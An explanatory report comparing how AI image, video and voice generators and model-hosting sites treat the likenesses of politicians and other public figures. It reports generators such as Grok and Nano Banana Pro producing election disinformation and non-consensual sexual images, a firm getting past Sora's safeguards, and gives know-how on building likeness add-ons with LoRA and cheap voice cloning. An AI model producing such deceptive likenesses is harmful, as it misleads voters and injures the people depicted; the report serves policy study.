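OpenAI released Sora 2 with a new app on 30 September 2025, and the model could generate video with matching speech and sound effects (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). OpenAI had relaxed its image rule six months earlier, but it blocked living public figures in video by default.

Public figures could allow Sora users to depict them by enrolling. New users recorded a video of themselves from several angles and recorded themselves speaking, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. Sora stored their appearance and voice as a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character". Only people the public figure had approved could then depict them, until the figure withdrew permission. The block stayed in place for everyone else.

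Owners also had some control after giving permission. They could see every video containing their character, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete or report any of them. A stricter setting limited large changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. Owners could therefore influence what their character was shown saying or doing, which a consent check alone does not allow. A senator, for example, could have let two staff members use their character and reviewed every draft.

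The arrangement would have worked less well for a senator who wanted the public to join in and opened permission to everyone. The senator's staff would have had to keep reviewing strangers' videos and deleting the bad ones, probably after some people had already saved copies.

Customers who made videos from uploaded photographs only had to attest that they had consent. OpenAI limited the content of these videos more tightly than that of videos with characters. It also still blocked public figures, so an attestation should not have been enough to animate a picture of the president. For a mayor whose face the system did not recognise, the main protections were the customer's attestation and the content limits.

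### Dead public figures

Nobody can record a character after death, so a strict opt-in rule would have excluded every historical figure. OpenAI initially allowed them all instead. Michigan Public reported videos of John F. Kennedy, Malcolm X and Princess Diana, among others. Relatives of some of the people shown protested. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

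OpenAI then gave families a way to opt out. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* reported that the company was making special provision for public figures who were "recently deceased". OpenAI did not define "recently", so families could not tell what the cutoff was.

Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968, stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racist stereotypes. One fake showed him swearing during his most famous speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On 16 October, just over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that the company had paused videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

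In that announcement, OpenAI recognised "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but also said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. When these principles conflict, the family's wishes take priority. Gizmodo reported that representatives and estates could ask OpenAI to act for other figures too. Since an estate could obtain a block after 57 years, the word "recently" did little to limit who could request one.

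OpenAI had not settled who counted as a public figure under the new arrangement, according to Digital Watch's *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI*, which expected the company to handle requests case by case. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, worried about the precedent this set for free speech. The worry is reasonable, particularly for politicians, because historians, teachers and satirists have good reasons to portray a dead president in ways his family would dislike, and a family that controls the likeness can refuse all of them. California already gives heirs rights in a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. If OpenAI followed the same period everywhere, Kennedy's family could object until 2033.

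Dead politicians arguably warrant less protection than living ones, because they are not standing for election and most viewers know that Kennedy could not have recorded a new speech. But a convincing fake of Kennedy could still endorse a living candidate, which would harm voters. OpenAI's arrangement depends on complaints, and an estate with the right to complain may not care about the election.

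### Bryan Cranston and the living

The rule for living people also failed at times. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that people were generating his face without permission and contacted SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. OpenAI then promised, in a joint statement, stronger safeguards for the voices and likenesses of people who had not opted in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. Cranston thanked the company, and the union's president, Sean Astin, welcomed the commitment to opt-in. OpenAI also said its approach matched the principles of the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorised digital replicas.

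Sora had already barred videos of living public figures, IBTimes UK reported, so the statement was mainly a promise to enforce an existing rule better. The promise covered all individuals, including politicians, although the people who negotiated it came from the entertainment industry. The episode is not encouraging for less famous people, because the block had missed an internationally known actor and was corrected after he complained through a union with a direct interest in the subject. A state legislator would have been harder for the system to recognise and might not have known whom to call. OpenAI did not say how many videos the block had missed or how much it improved afterwards.

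### After Sora

On 24 March 2026, a day after publishing its rules on photographs and characters, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI also said it would not support video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the API that let other companies build on the model, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

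Sora's shutdown may not be permanent, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company intends to bring the product back. Until it does, OpenAI's customers can generate a politician's likeness only as a still image, under the looser image rule, and the stricter video rule applies to no current product.

### Why video had stricter rules

OpenAI said it treated the two differently because Sora was more realistic than its image generator and added motion and audio. Audio is the most convincing of these reasons. A still picture can show a governor in a prison cell, but it usually needs a caption to convey a claim. A video can show the governor confessing in a familiar voice, as in the false confessions that the Center for Countering Digital Hate produced with voice-cloning tools, and viewers can understand it without a caption wherever it is shared.

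Video is also harder to inspect than images. For an image, a moderator model checks one finished picture, but for Sora it had to check many sampled frames and a transcript that left out the sound of the voice. OpenAI admitted that perfect protection for audio was difficult. Blocking living public figures by default made sense because it reduced the number of requests that depended on a less reliable filter. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious because it was distributing the videos through the app's feed as well as making them.

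Realism is a weaker reason for stricter rules on Sora videos than on ChatGPT images than it was in 2025. OpenAI has warned with each of its last two image releases that greater realism could allow more convincing political deepfakes. Still pictures also lack the lip movements and unnatural gestures that can reveal a fake video. If realism alone justified an opt-in rule for Sora, the case for one in ChatGPT has grown with every release, but OpenAI has kept the default and relied on filters.

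The technology also doesn't explain how Sora treated the dead. A video of Kennedy had the same realism, motion and sound as one of a sitting senator, yet Sora allowed the Kennedy video unless his family objected. OpenAI must have weighed something else, probably the value of historical speech and the fact that the dead can't enrol.

Sora's consent rule, like any such rule, also blocked satire, such as the advertisement with Governor Newsom and his robotic machine. An exception for obviously unrealistic video would have preserved some of that speech, though OpenAI would have had trouble policing the boundary with less reliable filters. It has since tried a version of this compromise with still images. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, it began turning images of election interference into cartoons in October 2026. Pearl (2026) judged the measure worthwhile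 but limited in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*.

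## Google, Meta and xAI: the Tow Center's test of six generators

In October 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism compared six image and video generators by asking each to show well-known people at a protest. The researchers used fifteen politicians, technology executives and other public figures. The Columbia Journalism Review's report on the test, *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), gives results for five of the generators by name.

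| Generator | Whom it would show |
|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | All fifteen, though its picture of Zohran Mamdani was inaccurate |
| Meta AI | Everyone except Taylor Swift, though its picture of Mamdani was inaccurate |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | About half, including J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York |
| Gemini (Google) | Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo, after an update that month |
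| Sora (OpenAI) | Only people who had made their own "cameo" available, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |

Sora's safeguards withstood these plain requests. But within a day of the app's release, Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, had used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes with it.

The protest scene shows whose face a generator will draw, but it is a weak test of whether the generator will help somebody deceive. Attending a protest is lawful, and a picture of Harris with a placard could be a joke, an insult or a compliment. A generator that accepted all fifteen people might still have refused to show them stuffing a ballot box. ChatGPT's result is the hardest to interpret, because the Princeton study of 2024 found that OpenAI's filter often blocked one wording of a request and accepted another. With a different prompt, ChatGPT might have accepted a different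 half of the fifteen people.

Mamdani is the most useful case for judging how the generators treat less famous politicians. He was a candidate for mayor and had been widely known for only a few months. Grok and Meta AI both generated inaccurate images of his face, probably because they were trained on too few pictures of him. This gave him some protection, but no company had chosen to provide it, and a newer model could remove it.

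CJR also reported that neither Google nor OpenAI had allowed images or videos of public figures a year earlier. OpenAI had since loosened its image rule, but Gemini was among the most restrictive generators in the Tow Center's testing until Google's image release in October. CJR inferred from the people Gemini would now draw that Google had changed its policy.

### The 2024 tests and Midjourney's block

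Image generators already differed widely during the 2024 American election campaign. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* tested 40 prompts about the presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 runs, including convincing images of Biden in a hospital bed, Trump in a jail cell and boxes of ballots in a dumpster. Midjourney failed most often, in 26 of its 40 runs (65%), compared with about a third of runs for the other three combined. All except DreamStudio had specific policies on election disinformation.

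xAI released an image generator in Grok on 13 August 2024. Within a week, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, had compared it with Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E on 20 prompts based on false news stories. Brewster and Rubinson (2024), in *Grok AI’s New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, reported that Grok made 16 of the pictures, Midjourney nine and DALL·E two. They also listed the prompts, nine of which named a politician. Separating those nine from the rest changes how Midjourney looks.

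| Generator | Pictures made from the 9 prompts naming a politician | Pictures made from the other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 6 | 10 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 9 |
| DALL·E | 0 | 2 |

Midjourney had announced in March 2024 that it would block all requests for images of Biden and Trump before the election. In NewsGuard's test, it also refused prompts about Harris, Emmanuel Macron and the presidents of Ukraine, China and the Philippines, but it drew masked men stealing ballot boxes from a polling station in Venezuela. The block did much less to prevent misleading images of elections than to prevent fake images of politicians. NewsGuard's prompts differed from the Center's, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure how much the block reduced Midjourney's failures.

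Grok's refusals seemed inconsistent. It declined to show Xi Jinping having a stroke, saying it would not depict anyone's medical conditions, but it drew Biden in hospice care. In a separate test that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate got Grok to produce pictures of Harris taking drugs and Trump sick in bed, according to The Independent's *X’s AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*.

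Midjourney's terms of service now prohibit making images for political campaigns or to influence an election. The rule covers a county commissioner as well as a president, but it is harder to automate than a block on two names because a prompt rarely reveals how the customer will use the picture.

### Google's rule about intent

During the 2024 campaign, Google extended its existing restrictions on answers about elections to Gemini's image generation. Its current rule for customers is more permissive. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars them from impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", and from helping to spread misleading claims about democratic processes in order to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

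Google's separate *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* describe what the model should avoid producing. They cover violence, sexual material, harassment and factual errors that could harm somebody's health, safety or finances, but have no section on public figures or elections. Whether a customer breaks a rule by asking Gemini for a realistic picture of the president therefore depends largely on the customer's intentions.

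NewsGuard tested Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that Google released on 20 November 2025. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) report that analysts turned 30 false claims from that autumn into short prompts. The generator made a convincing picture for every claim on the first attempt, including all nine that involved public figures. One showed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, at a podium, linking the use of Tylenol during circumcisions to autism. Three times, the generator added convincing details that nobody had requested. For example, when the analysts asked for a false MSNBC report, it included one of the channel's real presenters.

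The prompts give a filter little evidence of intent, since a teacher preparing a lesson on fake news could type the same words. But the pictures carried little disclosure. Google put a visible watermark in the corner, which NewsGuard could easily crop out, and added the invisible SynthID mark, which a viewer can check only with a detector. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), Gemini had stopped adding the visible watermark by October 2026. NewsGuard chose claims it knew to be false, so its 100% figure does not measure how often customers misuse the tool, but it does suggest that the generator made no serious attempt to recognise false stories already in circulation. Google asked NewsGuard for the images but did not comment on them.

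Google is stricter with video than with still images, as OpenAI was. Google Cloud describes a celebrity filter on Veo, and Google's newer video model, Gemini Omni, has a similar one. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer with a signed licence from an artist complained that the Omni filter was blocking videos of that artist. A campaign with its candidate's permission could have the same problem. Google's policy treats impersonation the same way in still images and videos, so the difference comes from the filters.

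Google's written rule for advertisers is stricter than its generator's rule on impersonation. In November 2026, Google added a note to its advertising policy stating that AI impersonations of public figures are not allowed even if the ad discloses the use of AI (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI*). Google called this a clarification that did not change its enforcement. A customer could therefore make a clearly labelled imitation of a senator without breaking the generator's rule, but could not run it as a Google ad.

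In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), who heads trust and safety at Google, promised "additional protections to limit the creation of misleading election-related images" but did not describe them. Earlier, in June, Bernard (2026) had noticed the same omission in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Google's elections page discussed search, advertising and YouTube but not what Gemini or Veo would refuse to make. He added that Google's latest bulletin on influence operations mentioned no campaign that had used Google's own generators. That might mean that propagandists preferred other tools or that Google hadn't found those campaigns.

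### Meta's missing rule

Meta AI's behaviour in the Tow Center's test is hard to compare with a written rule because Meta has published little about what its generator should refuse. Bernard found nothing about Meta AI's safeguards in the company's statement on the 2026 elections. The terms for Meta's Llama AI models prohibit creating or promoting disinformation, which is the closest rule he cites.

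Meta's detailed rules cover what people post and advertise. Under its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Meta, 2026), advertisers must disclose some uses of AI in advertisements on those subjects. Meta rejects advertisements that lack a required disclosure and may penalise repeat offenders. Since 1 June 2026 it has also used software to detect advertisements made with other companies' AI tools, and it adds an "AI Info" label to them. Few voters are likely to see the label, because they have to open a menu on the advertisement and look at its details to find it. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI-Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) describes such labels as part of a broader move at Meta from removing content towards labelling it and leaving users to judge.

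Meta briefly made likenesses much more available than the other companies did. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, a generator inside Meta AI that let users put a person into a picture by tagging any adult's public Instagram account, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta did not notify the people shown, and anyone who objected had to opt out. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. A talent agency asked Meta to require opt-in, and SAG-AFTRA gave Instagram users instructions for opting out, Tubefilter (2026) reported. Meta replied that it had built the tool with strong controls, but dropped the tagging feature three days after launch, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026).

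Most of the objections came from people worried about actors, artists and private citizens, but candidates for local office had at least as much reason to worry, because a campaign needs a public account. The feature also gave the generator pictures of people it couldn't otherwise depict. In 2025, Meta AI could not draw Mamdani accurately from his name. Tagging an account would have made a school board candidate nearly as easy to depict as a president.

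Dropping the feature did not solve the general problem. Meta AI still generates images from text requests, and in October 2026 it produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, Ahmed reports.

### Grok's restrictions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, builds Grok into his social network, X, so a user can ask for a picture and publish it in the same place. In 2026 the company restricted what Grok could do to pictures of real people, but it was responding to sexual images, not political ones.

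Since the summer of 2025, people had been using Grok's account on X to make sexually explicit deepfakes, mostly of women and girls. By early January they were making nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive or "nudified" images, according to Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that assesses technology for families. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that the French government accused Grok on 2 January of generating "clearly illegal" content. Some of the images showed minors, although xAI's policy already prohibited sexualising children.

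A week later, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, whose card details might help it identify abusers, according to Fortune (2026). ElevenLabs had taken a similar step in 2023. Critics objected that payment did not prevent the abuse. On 14 January, xAI announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. X also said that Grok would no longer generate pictures of real people undressed where such images were illegal. By then, California's attorney general was investigating, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

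The measures did not fully work. Reuters journalists found in early February that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people without their consent, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

These restrictions protect politicians, like anyone else, from fake images of them in a bikini, but don't cover a fake image of a politician taking a bribe. That falls under the acceptable use policy that took effect on 14 August 2026, which now appears under the name SpaceXSI (2026). The policy prohibits deceptively impersonating a real person, showing someone "in a defamatory manner" or "in a false light", and fabricating endorsements or evidence. It applies to anything customers make with the service, including pictures and videos. A fake photograph of a governor being arrested would almost certainly break it, but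 a cartoon of the governor as a robot probably wouldn't.

xAI's written rule is therefore fairly strict about deception, arguably stricter than Google's, which depends on whether the customer intends to deceive. xAI has no rule specifically on elections. A false voting date might fall under the ban on misrepresenting "other information", but a customer would have to read the policy closely to notice. When Brennan Center researchers tested Grok in 2026, its output included the sentence "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities," Ahmed writes. A chatbot's description of its own rules is poor evidence of what the company intends, but this one matches the policy's list fairly well.

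Grok made all fifteen protest pictures in October 2025, ten months before the current policy took effect, so they can't show whether xAI enforces it. The January episode is more informative about enforcement, because xAI had a rule against sexualising children but added technical limits only after governments and the public objected.

### Finding fakes on YouTube

Google allows Gemini to draw politicians, and it also gives politicians a way to find fakes of themselves. YouTube's likeness detection tool searches uploaded videos for a participant's face. In September 2025, YouTube offered it to all members of its Partner Program, which pays creators, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). A pilot for officials, candidates and journalists followed in March 2026. In May, YouTube opened the tool to any adult with a channel, according to Okumoko's *How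 to protect yourself from YouTube deepfakes* (2026). Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* now lists the tool among the company's services for candidates.

To enrol, a candidate needs a YouTube channel, a government-issued identity document and a short video of their own face. YouTube says verification can take up to five days. It builds a template from that video and from images of the candidate's face in their own uploads. Its software then scans each new video once, at upload, and adds possible matches to a private list. The candidate can review the list or let staff do so by making them managers or editors of the channel.

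Because the tool scans only once, it may miss a fake posted before the candidate enrolled. It also compares only faces, although YouTube said it was working to add voices in 2026. A cloned voice over a campaign logo would contain no face to match. The candidate can still report either video by hand, but somebody has to notice it first.

To have a video removed from YouTube, the candidate submits a privacy complaint. Reviewers consider whether the video is realistic, whether it discloses the use of AI, whether it has value as parody, satire or public-interest material, and whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate. YouTube may give the uploader time to edit the video before it makes the final decision. It generally rejects complaints from colleagues and employees of the person shown, though a lawyer may act for that person.

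Unlike a generator, a reviewer in this process can see the caption and any disclosure, and can keep a satirical video of a governor while removing a false confession. The search also covers videos made with anyone's software, whereas Google's filters affect only requests to Google. The process suits unknown candidates because they supply their own faces instead of waiting for a company to add them to a blocklist.

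False matches also do less harm in YouTube's system than in a blocklist for voice cloning. If YouTube's software makes a mistake, the enrolled person sees an irrelevant video on a list and the uploader loses nothing, whereas a customer whom a blocklist mistakes for a senator loses the clone. YouTube warns that the list may include genuine clips of the participant, which it can't remove under the privacy rules. Without that limit, a politician could use the tool to get rid of embarrassing footage.

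A generator that refuses to make a false confession prevents it from reaching anyone, while YouTube can act only after the video has been published, matched, reported and reviewed. The uploader may also get time to respond, so the decision may come too late for a fake posted on the eve of a vote. Likeness detection works only on YouTube, so it can't find a Gemini picture posted on X or sent to a group chat. Google has reason to use both refusals and detection, especially for the realistic pictures of politicians that Gemini now readily produces.

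### Cuomo's advertisement

The strongest case against banning politicians' likenesses altogether is that politicians may want to use their own, as Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of New York, did in October 2025. His first advertisement for the general election for mayor showed an AI-generated Cuomo trading on the New York Stock Exchange, driving a subway train and washing windows high above the street. His rival, Mamdani, asked whether a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one.

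Few viewers would have thought the scenes were real, and Cuomo had plainly agreed to appear in them. Yet DALL·E's 2024 rule would have blocked the pictures, and HeyGen's ban on political content would still exclude the advertisement. A general ban stops politicians from using a tool that any shop can use to advertise, and it is hard to name anyone this protects.

CJR worried that politicians who openly embrace AI video make it easier for technology companies to justify removing safeguards. Anika Collier Navaroli, a Tow Center fellow who used to work in content moderation, said the practice was "normalizing something that's going to be really bad when used in malicious ways". She may be right about the effect on public attitudes, but Cuomo's example supports looser rules only for people who consent, an exception Sora already had. It gives no reason to let strangers make realistic videos of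 him.

Politicians' use of each other's likenesses is harder to accommodate. In the same week as Cuomo's advertisement, Trump posted a video mocking Democratic leaders, and Governor Newsom posted videos of an oafish, cartoonish Vance. A year earlier, Newsom had announced that people could no longer knowingly distribute deceptive deepfakes in election communications. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January 2026, Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted an AI-generated video of a fellow Republican, Representative Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" without disclosing the use of AI.

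A consent rule would allow Cuomo's advertisement and block all of these. A rule against realistic deception would probably also allow Newsom's cartoonish Vance, but still block the fabricated, lifelike video of a Texas Senate candidate that members of Congress complained about in an August 2026 letter to Meta (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). Cornyn's video would be a closer call, because the premise makes the joke obvious but he did not label it.

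## Open-weight models: cloning without a provider

Consent rules and deception rules both need somebody to apply them. Gemini runs on Google's computers, so Google can refuse when a customer asks for a realistic picture of a senator. A person who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer, and the company that trained it never learns what they made. With an open-weight model, three of the nine points at which a hosted service can step in disappear, and the other six are weaker.

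| Control on a hosted service | On the user's own computer |
|---|---|
| Account | The user needs no account to run the model |
| Written policy | Survives as licence terms, but the maker rarely knows who broke them |
| Consent check | Nobody asks for consent |
| Blocklist | Nobody compares the sample with a list |
| Prompt filter | The maker can supply one, but the user decides whether to run it |
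| Inspection of the output | The maker can supply a checker, but the user decides whether to run it |
| Provenance mark | Survives if the software adds it and the user leaves it in place |
| Tracing | A mark may identify the model, but there is no account to find |
| Ban | The maker can withdraw the files, but not the copies people already have |

### What a maker can leave out

A maker can also limit a model before releasing it. For example, a company could remove captioned photographs of politicians from the training data, so that typing a governor's name would produce a stranger's face. This protection lasts only until somebody trains the governor's likeness back in, which takes little effort. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that people were making add-on models of particular individuals from as few as 20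 pictures, in about 15 minutes, on a consumer computer with a powerful graphics card.

Most of these add-ons use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set alongside them. Suppose one layer of the original model is a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of numbers, *W*. The adapted model replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 1,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 1,000. The add-on needs 32,000 numbers for that layer, about 3% of the original million. Because the files are small, people can share thousands of them, each adding one face to the same general-purpose model.

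Open-weight models weaken the accidental protection that Zohran Mamdani had in 2025, when Grok and Meta AI had probably seen too few pictures to draw him accurately. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model on pictures of a candidate, and most candidates have 20 pictures of themselves on their campaign website.

Leaving politicians out of the training data does even less to protect their voices, because a modern voice-cloning model can copy a speaker from a short sample even if that person's voice was not in its training data. Releasing a model without voice cloning may not offer lasting protection either. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* reports that researchers enabled a video model to clone voices with only one added layer and some further training, and that the modified model can produce audio alone about 30 times as fast as audio and video together. Anyone with the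 necessary skills and the parameters of a similar video model could attempt the same.

### How close open voice models are to hosted ones

In November 2026 Zyphra, a San Francisco company, released ZONOS3-Mini, a voice-cloning model small enough to run on a laptop or phone. On a Pixel 9 phone it generates speech in real time and starts speaking within 0.8 seconds. Zyphra also released the training code. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* compares the model with four hosted systems in English, German, Spanish and Chinese, and the table shows the three that cloned voices. Speaker-recognition software scored each clone's similarity to the real speaker out of 100, and speech-recognition software counted the mistakes in the words.

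| System | Similarity, clean recordings | Similarity, everyday recordings | Word errors, clean | Word errors, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 (hosted) | 85.0 | 76.4 | 2.49% | 3.30% |
| ElevenLabs v4 (hosted) | 82.9 | Not given | 2.07% | 2.97% |
| Inworld TTS 2 (hosted) | 71.5 | 61.4 | 2.42% | 3.89% |
| ZONOS3-Mini (open-weight) | 83.1 | 77.5 | 2.55% | 5.00% |

The free model is about as good as the best paid ones at reproducing a likeness. It makes more mistakes when the sample is an everyday recording, but a person who wants one false sentence can keep trying until it comes out right.

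Two features of the test make the model look slightly better than it is. Its developers had fine-tuned it with rewards from the same two kinds of software that later graded it. The similarity score also measures something narrower than whether a clone sounds like the person. Across all the languages in the test, ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 81.2 on average, while a second genuine recording of the speaker scored 73.8. The clones probably scored higher because they also copy features of the sample, such as the sound of the microphone or the speaker's mood that day.

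Results from human listeners are more mixed. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that native speakers in a blind test preferred clones made by Voxtral TTS, which the French company Mistral released in March 2026, to those of ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons. But Mistral ran that test itself, and ElevenLabs has since released v4. In June 2026, the best open-weight model scored 1117 on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, which ranks speech models by blind user votes, and the best model overall scored 1224. On the usual scale for such rankings, that gap means listeners would prefer the leader about 65% of the time. Only 15 of the 84 models were open-weight. Voters judged how natural the speech sounded, not whether it resembled a particular person, so a model could score poorly and still produce a recognisable clone of a president's voice.

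The models need very little audio. Voxtral accepts samples as short as three seconds, though longer samples help up to a point. When Saygili and colleagues tested instant clones of four speakers with their own commercial system, similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With longer samples, the speech began to degrade. A company would find it hard to add a first-time candidate to a blocklist if the only recording of them is one amateur video, but that video probably contains 20 seconds of usable speech.

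Developers differ in how much they say about impersonation. ZONOS3-Mini's report has no section on misuse. Mistral released Voxtral under a licence that forbids commercial use, which may matter to a company that wants to sell a service built on it. The restriction would not obviously cover an unpaid volunteer who makes a fake of a rival candidate.

### VibeVoice: a release Microsoft could not take back

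In 2024 Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2, which could imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio, because its developers considered it too dangerous for the public, according to the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024). But on 25 August 2025 the company openly released VibeVoice, a model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers.

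Microsoft released the model on the condition that users not impersonate a real person without explicit, recorded consent, even for satire. That is stricter than ElevenLabs' rule at the time of the Biden robocall, which exempted parody, but Microsoft had no user accounts to close or uploads to inspect. Microsoft also warned that people could misuse synthetic speech "to create convincing fake audio content for impersonation, fraud, or spreading disinformation".

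Eleven days after the release, Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose. According to a copy of its first notice, Microsoft (2025) had disabled the project page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". The current page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), states only that the company has removed the speech-generation code. The change makes sense, because Microsoft could not have prevented misuse of files that people had already downloaded. It hasn't described the misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether any of it involved politicians.

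VibeVoice remained in circulation. Zyphra's developers included its larger, seven-billion-parameter version in their comparison in November 2026, more than a year after the withdrawal. By then it was no longer especially good, scoring 76.1 for similarity against 81.2 for ZONOS3-Mini, a model about an eighth of its size.

Microsoft has since released a smaller real-time version with a set of ready-made voices. It still lists one of the original speech models but has disabled the online demonstration. Those steps probably deterred casual users, who would have tried the model in a browser or followed Microsoft's own instructions, but they could do little to stop people who already had the files.

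### Chatterbox: a watermark without an account

Resemble AI's hosted service required a spoken phrase in Consumer Reports' test, but the company also released a free open-weight model, Chatterbox. Its Turbo version needs about five seconds of reference audio, according to Resemble AI's *Chatterbox Turbo*. The software has no consent check, but by default it adds an inaudible watermark, PerTh, to each file. The company also published a free detector.

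Jin (2026) reports in *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* that the detector finds the mark in nearly all unaltered files. Resemble AI designed the mark to survive compression, editing and telephone lines. Surviving telephone lines would have mattered for the Biden robocall, which investigators first had only as telephone audio. But Jin acknowledges that the company had not published systematic tests against deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The mark also shows only that Chatterbox made the audio, not which version or which user. An investigator who found it in a fake of a governor could trace the audio to Resemble AI but not to the user, because the company keeps no account for a person who runs the model at home.

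The version that NVIDIA packaged for businesses also did not add the watermark by default, and developers had to ask Resemble AI for a separate key to add it. Elsewhere, the watermark depends on users running the software as released. Resemble AI calls removing it "explicitly against the intended use", but it published Chatterbox under the MIT licence, which allows people to modify the software, so the statement is closer to a request than a legal condition.

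In a comment to the standards agency NIST, Resemble AI had itself warned that criminals could clone politicians and called it "insufficient and reactive" to rely only on remedies that come after the harm. That criticism applies to watermarks, which help a journalist who checks the file but don't prevent it from existing or from reaching voters who never check.

In August 2026 Resemble AI left the voice business. Its chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, writes in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* (2026) that it will no longer sell voice generation to new customers, but that its existing voice models remain free to use. The company had more control over the service it sold than over its open models, which people have downloaded more than 17 million times. Chatterbox is now archived, without support or updates. In June, Jin had listed as future work a mark that could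 identify the user and tests against deliberate removal, but any progress on either is unlikely to reach the copies already in use.

### The sites that host the files

Most people get open-weight models from websites, which can still refuse to host them. Hawkins and colleagues studied two of the most popular sites: Civitai, which specialises in image models and add-ons for them, and Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind.

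Civitai hosted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. Nearly all were designed to generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. One user had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the uploaders had shared just one. The numbers jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the image model Flux. By December, 44.3% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai reproduced a real person.

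Few people seemed to be using these models for politics. Hawkins and colleagues found that the 100 most downloaded models depicted actors, musicians, performers in sexual content and internet personalities, plus two mixed groups, but no individual politician. Among about 2,000 models they examined more closely on both sites, 96% depicted women, and many showed signs of being intended for sexual use. This is evidence of serious harm, but not of an organised trade in fakes of candidates. These findings may understate interest in famous politicians, because a general model that has already learned a president's face can reproduce it without an add-on. That explanation doesn't apply to less famous politicians.

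On 22 May 2025, Civitai banned every depiction of a real person, including public figures in harmless settings and fan art of a character played by a recognisable actor (*Policy Update*, 2025). The company said it made the change mainly because continuing talks with payment companies required it, and also cited new laws such as America's Take It Down Act. None of its reasons concerned elections, so the ban removed a satirist's add-on for drawing a prime minister because of a dispute about pornography. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, as Hawkins and colleagues had recommended for hosting sites, which might allow some of these models back.

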